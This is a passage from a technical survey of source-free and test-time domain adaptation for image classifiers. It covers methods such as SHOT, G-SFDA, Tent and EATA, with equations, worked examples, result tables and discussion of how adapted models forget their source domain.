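Entropy alone is lowest for the model that puts every input in one class, because a model that separates the classes gives uncertain predictions on borderline inputs. With the diversity term added, the one-class model has the worst score of the four. But swapping the classes changes neither loss. Adaptation starts from the source model, so a complete swap is unlikely, but some groups of images can still end up aligned with the wrong vector.

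The diversity term also assumes that the classes are about equally common in the target. If one of two classes makes up 90% of target inputs, predictions that all give the correct class 99% probability have a summed loss of −0.29. Equally confident predictions that split the inputs evenly between the classes have a lower loss, −0.64, although at least 40% of them are wrong, as with perfectly aligned features.

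Entropy minimisation can also lock in early mistakes. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from the second of five classes, with predicted probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Raising the model's confidence would push it towards the first class. To reduce such errors, they add pseudo-labels that depend on how the target images cluster:

1. For each class, average the features of all target images, weighting each image by the probability the model gives that class.
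2. Label each image with the class whose average, or centroid, is closest in angle to its features.
3. Recompute the centroids from those labels, then label the images again.

Suppose features have two dimensions, and the classifier's vectors for "mug" and "bottle" point at 0 and 90 degrees. On the target data, the centroids for the two classes are at 10 and 50 degrees. An image at 40 degrees is closer to the vector for "mug", so the classifier labels it "mug". But it is closer to the centroid for "bottle", so its pseudo-label is "bottle", and training moves its features towards 90 degrees.

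With $\hat y(x)$ as the pseudo-label, the full loss for the feature extractor is

$$L(g) = L_{\text{ent}} + L_{\text{div}} - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \log p_{\hat y(x)}(x)$$

Liang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3 for images of objects and updated the pseudo-labels after each pass through the target set.

They tested SHOT on Office-Home, which contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. Each style serves in turn as the source for each of the others, giving 12 tasks. In VisDA-C, the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs. Average target accuracy was:

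| Losses used on the target | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Entropy | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Entropy and diversity | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Entropy, diversity and ordinary pseudo-labels | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| Entropy, diversity and centroid pseudo-labels | 71.8% | 82.9% |

The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 67.6% and 76.4%, even though they trained on the source data. Most of SHOT's gain came from combining the entropy and diversity terms. On Office-Home, the entropy term alone left the model less accurate than it was without adaptation. Centroid-based pseudo-labels improved accuracy over ordinary ones by 1.5 points on Office-Home but gave no improvement on VisDA-C.

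The VisDA-C average also obscures a drop in accuracy on cars, from 67.6% to 57.3%, while accuracy on trucks rose from 8.0% to 58.2%. The diversity term may have contributed to the drop, because the classes in VisDA-C are not equally common, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

### Asking for accuracy on both domains

Freezing the classifier does not stop a model from forgetting. Suppose a developer freezes the threshold at 0 in the one-threshold toy problem and instead trains an offset that the model subtracts from every input. Adaptation sets the offset to 1.5, which changes the error in both domains exactly as moving the threshold did.

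Liang and colleagues reported accuracy only on the target domain. In *Generalized Source-free Domain Adaptation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy on both domains and found that SHOT lost 12 points of source accuracy on Office-Home and 24 on VisDA. Their method, G-SFDA, combines a training signal for the target with a way of preserving accuracy on the source.

The training signal comes from neighbouring images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust your Good Friends*, a later development of the idea, explain that target features may fit the source classifier badly and still form clear clusters. G-SFDA finds the nearest neighbours of each target image in feature space and trains the model to predict the same class for both. For an image $x$ and its neighbour $x'$, the loss is

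$$-\log \sum_k p_k(x)\, p_k(x')$$

If the model predicts 60–40 for an image and 90–10 for its neighbour, the loss is 0.54. Changing the image's prediction to 90–10 reduces the loss to 0.20. Putting every image in one class would reduce it further, so G-SFDA also needs a term that balances the classes. The 2023 version gives more weight to reciprocal neighbours, which are pairs of images that are each among the other's nearest neighbours.

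To protect the source, G-SFDA gives each domain its own attention vector over the channels, which are the separate numbers in the feature list. Each entry is close to 0 or 1 and turns a channel off or on for that domain. During adaptation, the method multiplies the gradient for weights attached to channel $i$ by $1 - a_i$, where $a_i$ is the source attention. A channel that the source uses therefore keeps its weights, while an unused channel can change freely. This resembles the Fisher penalty in EWC, but with locks in place of springs. The locks apply only at the end of the feature extractor, so earlier layers can still change, which may explain some of the remaining forgetting in these results:

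| Model | VisDA source | VisDA target | Office-Home source | Office-Home target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 99.6% | 48.1% | 83.9% | 59.2% |
| SHOT | 75.7% | 82.2% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| G-SFDA | 90.4% | 85.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On Office-Home, G-SFDA matched SHOT's accuracy on the target data and avoided most of SHOT's drop in accuracy on the source data. This is good evidence that much of SHOT's forgetting was unnecessary, at least on these images.

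G-SFDA's practical value depends on whether the domain of each image is known. If it is, a developer can keep the source model alongside the adapted one, using another 173 MB for VisDA, and lose no source accuracy. In *Variational Model Perturbation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, Jing, Zhen and colleagues (2022) care about source accuracy because the domain may be unknown in deployment, leaving no way to tell when to switch back to the source model. But G-SFDA also requires a choice between two attention vectors. Yang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the domain, and a developer could use the same classifier to choose between two complete models. G-SFDA would then have only the advantage of storing most weights once.

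### Class information and domain information overlap

Kundu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Discriminability and Transferability for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, asked what a developer could do before handing over the model. They consider a vendor who trains one source model for many clients, each with a different target domain and no labels. The model's features should have two properties. Discriminability is how easily a classifier with labels could separate the classes using those features. Transferability is how similar the features are across domains. Kundu and colleagues measure them with

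$$\gamma_D = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa, \qquad \gamma_T = 1 - d_H$$

Here $\kappa$ is the joint error, written $\lambda$ in the earlier bound. The divergence $d_H$ runs from 0, when a domain classifier cannot separate the domains, to 1, when it separates them perfectly.

Features that are the same for every image have a transferability of 1. With two balanced classes, any classifier using them is wrong half the time in both domains, so $\kappa = 1$ and discriminability is only 0.5. The perfectly aligned but mismatched features in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample have the same two scores.

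In practice, transferability and discriminability conflict because the image details that differ between domains also help a model tell classes apart. Kundu and colleagues use computer-generated and real street scenes. Reducing each image to its edges removes the colour and texture that differ between the domains, which raises transferability. But a model needs colour and texture to tell a road from a pavement or a hedge, so discriminability falls. A client without labels can do little to restore the information the vendor removed.

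Their remedy is to remove only part of the domain information. They mix each image $x$ with a more generic version of itself, $x_g$:

$$x_m = \lambda x_g + (1-\lambda)x$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is the mixing ratio, not the joint error, and they set it to 0.1. The generic version can be the image's edges. The mixing can instead happen in feature space, where $x_g$ is the average of the features of several restyled copies of the image. Both the vendor and the client train on the mixed data. The client then trains briefly on the original target images, so the finished model does not need mixing when in use.

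On Office-Home, mixing in feature space raised the target accuracy of NRC, a neighbour-based method, from 72.2% to 73.8%. It also raised the accuracy of SHOT++, the extension of SHOT in *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020), from 73.0% to 74.5%. Edge mixing gained about half as much on Office-Home, but worked better than feature mixing for labelling the pixels of street scenes.

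The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Kundu and colleagues prove that mixing never increases $d_H$, but they assume that a classifier can separate the original domains perfectly. This assumption already puts $d_H$ at its maximum of 1, so mixing could not have increased it. They have no corresponding proof for $\kappa$, and argue from measurements that mixing preserves class information. High discriminability would not rule out forgetting, because it means that some classifier could do well on both domains with these features, while the adapted model's classifier may still do badly on the source.

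### Replacing the features or keeping the weights

In *On-target Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that if target accuracy is the goal, a model should learn its features from target images, so they do not try to preserve the source features. Their method first adapts the source model with SHOT or with Tent, which adapts a model during use by lowering its prediction entropy. The adapted model then becomes the teacher.

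The student is a new network that has never trained on source images. It first learns features without labels through contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to different images. The student then trains on the teacher's pseudo-labels for ten passes through the data and becomes the next teacher. Before each new round, Wang and colleagues reset the student's weights to those learned by contrastive learning, which discards the errors in its weights but keeps the improved pseudo-labels.

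On VisDA-C, a SHOT teacher with 101 layers reached an average accuracy of 82.3%, and its 18-layer student reached 85.9%. With a much weaker Tent teacher, which had not trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.9% over three rounds and to 58.9% over nine. Accuracy was lower, at 45.3%, when the student started from source features instead of target features.

The student receives source knowledge only through the teacher's labels for target images. Wang and colleagues did not report the student's accuracy on source images, and nothing in the procedure preserves it. A developer who needs both domains would have to keep the source model as well. The method also needs enough target images for contrastive learning. For Office-Home, Wang and colleagues skipped that stage and started the student from a model trained on labelled images, which reduced the gain over a Tent teacher to 3 points.

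Jing and colleagues took the opposite approach and left the source weights where they were. Their method, variational model perturbation, adds random noise to each weight:

$$w_t = w_s + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

During adaptation, the method learns the size of the noise, $\sigma$, but keeps the average noise at zero. The training objective combines SHOT's losses, computed with noisy weights, and a penalty for moving away from a preset noise distribution. The weights in each convolutional filter share one $\sigma$, so a 50-layer network has about 600,000 values to learn instead of 24 million. At test time, the method draws ten sets of noise.

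It isn't obvious why the noise should help. In the toy problem it would do nothing, because noise that is symmetric around a threshold of 0 leaves the average decision boundary at 0 and target error at 34.9%. But in a deep network, noise in one layer can change the average output of later layers. Jing and colleagues also update the batch-normalisation averages, which can correct a simple shift without any noise. Updating those averages alone worked less well than the full method, so the noise seems to contribute. The noise was larger for harder shifts and in later layers, and removing it from the last few layers reduced accuracy considerably.

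In their tests on Office-Home, accuracy was:

| Model | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 83.6% | 59.1% |
| SHOT | 71.7% | 70.4% |
| Variational perturbation | 76.6% | 71.6% |

Perturbation was better than SHOT on both domains but lost 7 points on the source, because noise and new normalisation averages change the model's predictions even when the weights stay fixed. G-SFDA, which is missing from this comparison, lost about 2 points on the source in its own tests and scored less than a point lower on the target. One clear advantage of perturbation is that a developer who has stored the original normalisation averages can restore them, remove the noise and recover the source model exactly.

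### Vision-language models as outside teachers

In 2025 and 2026, many of the most accurate source-free methods used a second model alongside the source model. The usual choice is CLIP, a vision-language model trained on a very large collection of images with text. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a mug".

Tang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Denoising for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, warn that CLIP is not always the better judge. It is a generalist, and may miss details that a source model learned from data chosen for the task. Their method, ProDe, corrects CLIP's class scores $v$ by the change in the adapting model:

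$$v' = v - \omega(s - t)$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the scores from the source model and the current model, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the correction. At the start $s$ equals $t$, so the method uses CLIP's scores unchanged. Suppose that later CLIP gives two classes scores of 2.0 and 1.8, the source model gives 1.5 and 0.5, and the current model gives 0.5 and 1.5. With $\omega = 1$, the corrected scores are 1.0 and 2.8, and the label changes. This is useful if the current model has moved towards the right answer. If it has drifted towards its own mistakes, the correction adds those mistakes to the teacher's labels.

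*Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes DIFO++, a method that alternates between two steps. It first tunes the phrases that CLIP compares with each image, keeping CLIP's weights fixed, so that CLIP's predictions share more information with those of the adapting model. It then trains the adapting model on the images that model is still most uncertain about, using a blend of both models' predictions as pseudo-labels. Like SHOT's loss six years earlier, the loss includes a term that balances the classes to prevent collapse.

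DIFO++ scored 84.5% on Office-Home, compared with 71.9% for SHOT and 73.6% for SiLAN. Tang and colleagues call SiLAN the best earlier method without CLIP, but their results table lists 80.3% for UCon-SFDA, which doesn't use CLIP either. CLIP scored 76.1% without any adaptation, and SHOT scored 79.5% when it used CLIP's image encoder. More than half of the improvement over SHOT therefore came with CLIP's features, before any of the new training steps were added. CLIP made less difference on VisDA, where DIFO++ scored 90.5% and UCon-SFDA scored 89.6%.

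Models still forgot their source domain when they had a better teacher. Tang and colleagues also adapted models to three Office-Home domains in turn and tested them on the source after each one. With DIFO++, source accuracy fell from 92.6% to 77.8% for a model trained on art and from 93.8% to 71.8% for one trained on clip art. A model trained on product pictures fell from 94.8% to 79.3% after adapting to art and then clip art, but recovered to 85.6% after adapting to real-world photographs, without seeing any source images again.

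## 2020 to 2021: adapting during use through normalisation and entropy

SHOT goes over a collected set of target images many times before it makes a prediction. A car entering fog has to label each image as it arrives, so it needs a method that can learn from one image or a small batch. The methods proposed for this in 2019 and 2020 all change only part of the network, but they differ in which part they change and how long the change lasts.

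### A side task that needs no labels

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave an image classifier a second task. A program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. The program chose the angle, so it can check the prediction without a human label.

The network is shaped like a Y. Its early layers, with weights $\theta_e$, compute features for both tasks. One branch, $\theta_m$, uses them to predict the class, and the other, $\theta_s$, uses them to predict the rotation. Training on the source data minimises the sum of the class loss $l_m$ and the rotation loss $l_s$:

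$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e) + l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e) \,\right]$$

When a target image arrives, the method makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it and takes ten gradient steps on their rotation loss, changing only $\theta_e$. It then predicts the class with the updated features and the unchanged class branch, and discards the update. Because it restarts from the source model for every image, it cannot forget anything. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the update.

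The rotation task has to be part of the original training because a step that improves rotation predictions does not automatically improve class predictions. A step of size $\eta$ changes the class loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s \rangle$$

where the brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. Suppose there are two shared weights and the class gradient is (3, 1). If the rotation gradient is (2, −1), the inner product is 5, and a step of 0.1 lowers the class loss by about 0.5. If it is (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the same step raises the class loss by about 0.1. Sun and colleagues proved that a small step helps when the inner product is clearly positive and the class loss is smooth and convex. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition, but across 75 corrupted test sets the inner product still correlated strongly with the improvement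 in error, at 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one.

A developer cannot compute the classification gradient on unlabelled target images, so they must make the side task compatible with the main task beforehand. Xiao and Snoek explain that this is the purpose of joint training. Anyone who receives a finished classifier without a rotation branch therefore cannot use the method.

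On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the errors were:

| Model | Clean images | Average over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on classes only | 8.9% | 34.6% |
| Trained on both tasks, then fixed | 8.1% | 33.3% |
| Test-time training, standard | 7.9% | 31.0% |
| Test-time training, online | 8.2% | 20.4% |

Most of the gain came from keeping the updates. In the clean-image test, the online version started from the source model and adapted to clean images, so that column doesn't show whether it forgets. Sun and colleagues did not adapt a model to noise and then test a frozen copy on clean images.

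They did argue that forgetting "is not harmful" in their setting. The online version had a lower error than an earlier method on 13 of the 15 corruptions, even though the earlier method trained on the source data and the whole unlabelled test set together. Their explanation is that the earlier method had to find features that suited both domains, while theirs could specialise. This is a reasonable explanation of the gain on the target, but they did not measure whether accuracy on the source fell. They added that if an old image came back, it would go through test-time training again. That is a sufficient answer for the standard version, but the online version takes only one step per image. On ImageNet-C its accuracy was still rising towards the end of 50,000 images, so it might also take a long time to recover.

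The choice of side task matters too. Adapting through rotation prediction did not improve accuracy on aeroplanes in video frames. Many of those frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and even a person often can't tell whether a picture of a plane in the sky is upright. Later methods that Xiao and Snoek survey replaced rotation with other tasks, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image, but these methods still need a suitable side task and usually changes to the training stage.

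### Batch normalisation

Many image networks already contain a part that is easy to adapt without a side task. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that keeps a network's internal values in a steady range during training. With it, they matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 14 times fewer training steps. For each channel, the layer computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

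Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ by gradient descent, and they let it restore any range of values that later layers need.

During training, a batch normalisation layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch, but in use it applies fixed values estimated from the training data. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted each prediction to depend only on its own input, not on the other images in the batch.

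Fixed normalisation statistics cause trouble when the inputs shift. If fog lowers a channel's average, subtracting the clear-weather average no longer centres the channel, and later layers receive values outside the range they trained on. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) used new statistics to adapt models to a target domain. In 2020, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested the idea on corrupted images in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, and Nado, Padhy and colleagues did the same at about the same time in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*.

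Schneider and colleagues combine the stored source statistics, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, with the statistics $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ of a batch of $n$ target images:

$$w = \frac{n}{N+n}, \qquad \bar\mu = \mu_s + w\,(\mu_t - \mu_s), \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \sigma_s^2 + w\,(\sigma_t^2 - \sigma_s^2)$$

The target batch has weight $w$, and the constant $N$ makes the source statistics count as if they came from $N$ extra images in the batch. With $N=16$ and a batch of eight, the source statistics get two thirds of the weight. Setting $N=0$ ignores them, and letting $N$ grow without limit recovers the unadapted network.

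In the two-class toy problem, suppose the model subtracts $\bar\mu$ from its input and calls anything above zero "upper class". The source mean is 0, so this matches the source model until the inputs shift by 1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation would not change which side of the mean an input falls on, so only the mean matters. The errors on target batches large enough to give accurate means are:

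| Batch | Batch mean | Source mean only | Equal blend ($N=n$) | Batch mean only ($N=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes, equally common | 1.5 | 34.9% | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Upper class only | 2.5 | 0.6% | 10.6% | 50% |
| Lower class only | 0.5 | 69.1% | 59.9% | 50% |

Centring a balanced batch on its own mean removes the whole shift. But if a batch holds only one class, the extreme form of the label shift described earlier, centring it puts half of its inputs on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Blending in the source mean lowers the average error over the two one-class batches from 50% to 35.2%, which is still no better than leaving the model unadapted. Real streams can come close to this case. Maharana and colleagues note that the same kinds of object dominate consecutive frames filmed from a moving car.

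### What new statistics can correct

Schneider and colleagues report that replacing the statistics lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 62.2% when the new statistics came from all the images with the same corruption and severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined this score relative to AlexNet. Blending the source statistics with those from a batch of eight images lowered the score to 65.0%, and blending them with those from a single image lowered it to 71.4%. One image was enough to help because normalisation in a convolutional layer averages over all the positions in an image. Without the source statistics, a batch needed about eight images to beat the unadapted model.

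These gains suggest that features useful for recognising objects survive many corruptions, and that much of the damage is a change in their means and variances. The distance between the source and target statistics also correlated with the model's error, so it can serve as a warning signal that needs no labels. However, the relationship differed between noise, blur and other kinds of corruption.

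However, the inputs in a batch have to share one kind of shift. In the toy problem, if half the inputs arrive with 1.5 added and half with 1.5 subtracted, the batch mean is 0 and re-centring corrects nothing. Schneider and colleagues mixed all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C and found an error of 60.9% with new statistics and 61.1% without them. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) also found that performance with batch statistics depends on the batch size and the number of domains present, while performance with the source statistics stays stable.

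New statistics can also lower accuracy when there is little for them to correct. Nado and colleagues found that batch statistics reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-v2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. Models trained on very large collections gained little or nothing from new statistics on corrupted images. The largest such model that Schneider and colleagues tested was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and its mean corruption error rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Its training images had probably included many similar distortions, so its stored statistics may already have suited the corrupted images.

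Nado and colleagues also computed the statistics from the first batch of each corrupted set and kept them for all later batches. This worked almost as well as recomputing them for every batch. Each prediction no longer depends on the other images in its batch, but the stored values become wrong when the corruption changes.

### Tent

Wang and colleagues added entropy minimisation to the new statistics in Tent. It works on a finished network, without a side task or any change to the original training. For each batch of target images, Tent does the following:

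1. It normalises every channel in every normalisation layer with the mean and variance of the current batch. It discards the source statistics completely, which corresponds to $N=0$.
2. It predicts the classes and computes the average entropy of the predictions.
3. It updates the scale and shift of every channel to lower that entropy.

The loss $L$ is this average entropy, and the update is

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}$$

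where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The minus signs follow from the aim of minimising entropy. A diagram in *Tent* and the corresponding equations in the survey by Maharana and colleagues print plus signs, which would make the model less confident.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and all the others keep their source values. By default, Tent updates the scales and shifts after predicting, to save computation, so their new values first affect the next batch. The new statistics take effect immediately.

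Suppose the model gives one of two classes a probability of 0.6, and an update raises it to 0.9. The entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.325 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). This happens whether or not the favoured class is right, but the loss measured against the true label depends on which it is:

| Favoured class | Entropy | Loss against the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.673 → 0.325 | 0.51 → 0.11 |
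| Wrong | 0.673 → 0.325 | 0.92 → 2.30 |

Making a prediction more confident doesn't correct it, because the predicted class stays the same. Accuracy can improve only because all the images share the same scales and shifts, so changing these to make some predictions more confident also moves other images across the boundary between classes.

The gradient determines which images have the most influence. For two classes, let $z=\log(p/(1-p))$ be the score of the first class. Then

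$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

Gradient descent therefore pushes each score further from zero. The push is 0.10 when the model is 60% confident, peaks at 0.22 near 82%, and falls to 0.05 at 99%. Fairly confident predictions thus affect the update more than near-ties do. This helps if those predictions are mostly right, but it reinforces mistakes if the shift has made the model confidently wrong.

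### Tent's results

In the tests on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes, Wang and colleagues let every method adapt to the target images before predicting. At the highest severity, the average errors were:

| Method | Source data used in adapting | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | – | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Gradient reversal, as in DANN | Yes | 18.3% | 38.9% |
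| New statistics only | No | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| New statistics and pseudo-labels | No | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | No | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Tent beat a domain adaptation method that had access to the source data, but most of its improvement came from the normalisation statistics and the rest from entropy minimisation. The statistics account for 23.5 of the 26.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 24.6 of the 29.9 on CIFAR-100-C.

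On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, new normalisation statistics gave an error of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0% while predicting online. The best earlier method in the comparison that trained only on ImageNet had an error of 50.2%. Tent reached 42.3% when it adapted to all the images of a corruption before predicting. Liang, He and Tan (2023) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* that an online method can also make several passes over a collected target set, as source-free adaptation does.

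Tent also improved street-scene segmentation. A model trained on scenes from a video game scored 28.8 mIoU on the real streets of Cityscapes without adaptation, 31.4 with new normalisation statistics and 35.8 with Tent.

A test on digits shows how much Tent depends on the source model. When a model trained on photographed house numbers was adapted to handwritten digits, one pass of Tent reduced its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, probably because making the model more confident reinforced more wrong predictions than correct ones. A method that trained on source and target data together reduced the error in this direction to 38.7%.

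Tent did not help on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet-v2, whose images differ from the originals in ways nobody has clearly identified. Test-time training had slightly reduced the error on CIFAR-10.1, from 16.7% to 15.9%, a difference of 16 images out of 2,000. Entropy was also a loose guide to the loss against the true labels on CIFAR-100-C, where changes in the two had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

Restricting the update was essential in most of these tests. Wang and colleagues found that entropy minimisation over all the weights never improved on the source model, and that updating only the last layer helped at first but then did harm. On VisDA-C, however, a larger update worked better than the usual Tent with the same loss. Updating everything except the final classifier, as SHOT does, gave an error of 39.6%, compared with 45.6% for the usual Tent and 56.1% for the source model.

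### Statistics that return and parameters that drift

Tent changes two kinds of quantity, which behave very differently when the input changes from foggy images back to clear ones. One is the batch statistics, which Tent recomputes for each batch, so earlier batches don't affect them. The next balanced batch of clear images gives approximately the source values again, and a developer who kept the source statistics can restore them exactly. Any loss of accuracy on the source from this part of Tent therefore lasts for about one batch.

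The scale and shift do have a memory. After $k$ batches,

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_0 - \eta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial \gamma}$$

so every past batch still has an effect, including those whose predictions were wrong. Nothing in the entropy loss pulls the parameters back towards $\gamma_0$ and $\beta_0$. A developer could store those values cheaply, but would need to know when to restore them.

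In the toy problem, both parameters drift. The scale multiplies the distance from the threshold, and the shift moves the threshold. On a balanced target batch, the new mean puts the threshold at 1.5, which is already the best position. Raising the scale still lowers the entropy, but it changes no predicted classes, so accuracy stays the same. An input one unit above the threshold belongs to the upper class with probability 88%, but doubling the scale raises the model's probability to 98%, which makes the model overconfident.

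The shift is more dangerous. As in the earlier entropy example, the classes overlap so much that entropy is highest when the threshold is at 1.5. In a perfectly balanced batch the gradient is zero, but even a small imbalance pushes the threshold to one side, and later updates push it further in that direction. Tent would start this stream at the lowest possible error and then get worse.

Short tests give drift little time to build up. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 128, so one pass over the 10,000 images of a CIFAR-10-C corruption makes 79 updates. With their optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001, each update typically moves a parameter by no more than about 0.001, so a scale that starts at 1 stays roughly between 0.92 and 1.08. Ten rounds of all 15 corruptions would make 11,850 updates, and researchers later found that Tent can fail badly on such long streams.

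Wang and colleagues also shuffled the images, which kept the classes mixed within each batch. They report that Tent did not increase the error on clean ImageNet images, but not how a model adapted to one corruption performs on clean images afterwards. Their analysis of internal features gives some reason to expect a difference. On images with Gaussian noise, new normalisation statistics moved the features closer to those of the source model on clean images. Tent instead moved them closer to the features of a model trained on the target labels, which is useful for the target but means that Tent does more than undo the shift.

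### Networks without batch normalisation

Some networks, including the vision transformers common among newer image models, use layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance across the features of a single input. Group normalisation does the same for groups of channels within one image. Both compute new statistics for every input, in training and in use. They store no source statistics, so a developer cannot replace them, which is the step that produced most of Tent's gain on the CIFAR tests.

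Layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each input, doesn't remove the shift either. Suppose a sensor fault adds 1.5 to one feature out of 100. Batch normalisation with statistics computed from the new data averages each feature separately, so it subtracts the full 1.5. Layer normalisation averages over all the features, and the fault raises that average by only 0.015, so nearly the whole error remains.

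Networks without batch normalisation do tend to have lower error before adaptation. Sun and colleagues used group normalisation because a batch made from copies of one image gives poor batch statistics. Their unadapted network had an average error of 34.6% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 46.5% for the same network with batch normalisation. But on ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues measured a mean corruption error of 72.4% for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, compared with 76.7% for the batch-normalised version before adaptation and 62.2% after it. They suggest that the shift is still present in networks without batch normalisation, but in a form that is harder to correct.

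Tent can still update the learned scales and shifts in networks that use layer or group normalisation. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) found these networks more stable than batch-normalised ones when batches were small, mixed several types of data shift or contained unequal numbers of each class. They could still collapse, and a follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), links these collapses to test images that produce unusually large gradients.

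## 2022: forgetting is measured and two remedies are proposed

The drift in Tent's scales and shifts could reduce a model's accuracy on clean images. Yang and colleagues had measured such losses in 2021 for source-free adaptation. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), Niu, Wu and colleagues measured them for methods that adapt during use.

### Testing adapted models on clean images

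They adapted a ResNet-50 to each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C at the highest severity, and after each one tested it on the original ImageNet validation images. In one version of the test, they restored the model's source weights before each new corruption. In the other, they kept the changes from earlier corruptions.

Niu and colleagues' graphs show that, with the resets, Tent was less accurate on clean images than the source model after every corruption, and that more severe corruptions caused larger losses. Without the resets, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly after the first three corruptions and reached 0%. Their proposed method, EATA, stayed close to the original clean accuracy throughout the stream.

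Each model kept adapting while it classified the clean images, so the score measures how well it does on returning to clean images, including any recovery during the test. The 50,000 images make 782 batches of 64, which is enough for a slightly damaged model to recover, so the average can hide its initial loss. EATA may therefore have forgotten more than the graphs indicate. Tent's score of 0% is stronger evidence of forgetting, because the model did not recover even with fresh normalisation statistics and hundreds of further updates.

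### EATA: fewer images and a penalty

Like Tent, EATA updates only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. It changes which images contribute to the update, and adds a penalty for moving away from the source model. For an image $x$ with prediction entropy $E(x)$, the loss is

$$S(x)\,E(x) + \beta \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$$

where $S(x)$ is the weight of the image, $\theta_i^0$ is the source value of a parameter and $\omega_i$ is its importance.

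Two filters determine $S(x)$. The first gives an image a weight of zero if its entropy is above a cut-off $E_0$, and otherwise a weight of

$$e^{E_0 - E(x)}, \qquad E_0 = 0.4 \ln C$$

for $C$ classes. With 1,000 classes the cut-off is 2.76, which is the entropy of an even split between about 16 classes. An image just below the cut-off gets a weight of 1, and one that the model is completely sure about gets 15.8. Niu and colleagues chose this rule after finding that low-entropy images contributed most to adaptation and that adding very uncertain ones could reduce accuracy. Cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.5 times $\ln C$ worked best.

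The filter removes uncertain images but can't detect confident mistakes, which it gives more weight than Tent does. It also makes the updates larger, since every image it keeps has a weight of at least 1. To check whether larger steps alone explained the improvement, Niu and colleagues ran Tent at higher learning rates on images with severe Gaussian noise. Tent's error was 71.6% at the usual rate, 72.2% at four times that rate and 87.1% at ten times, compared with 65.0% for EATA.

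The second filter skips an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and a running average of EATA's recent predictions is at least 0.05 (0.4 on CIFAR-10). If the average is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 0.03 and passes. If one class makes up 2% of the average and the others share the rest equally, a fully confident prediction of that class has a similarity of 0.54, so EATA skips the image.

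Niu and colleagues introduced this filter to save computation, but it should also slow collapse, because a class that starts to dominate the predictions stops contributing to the updates. However, EATA also discards most images of a class that really is common in the stream.

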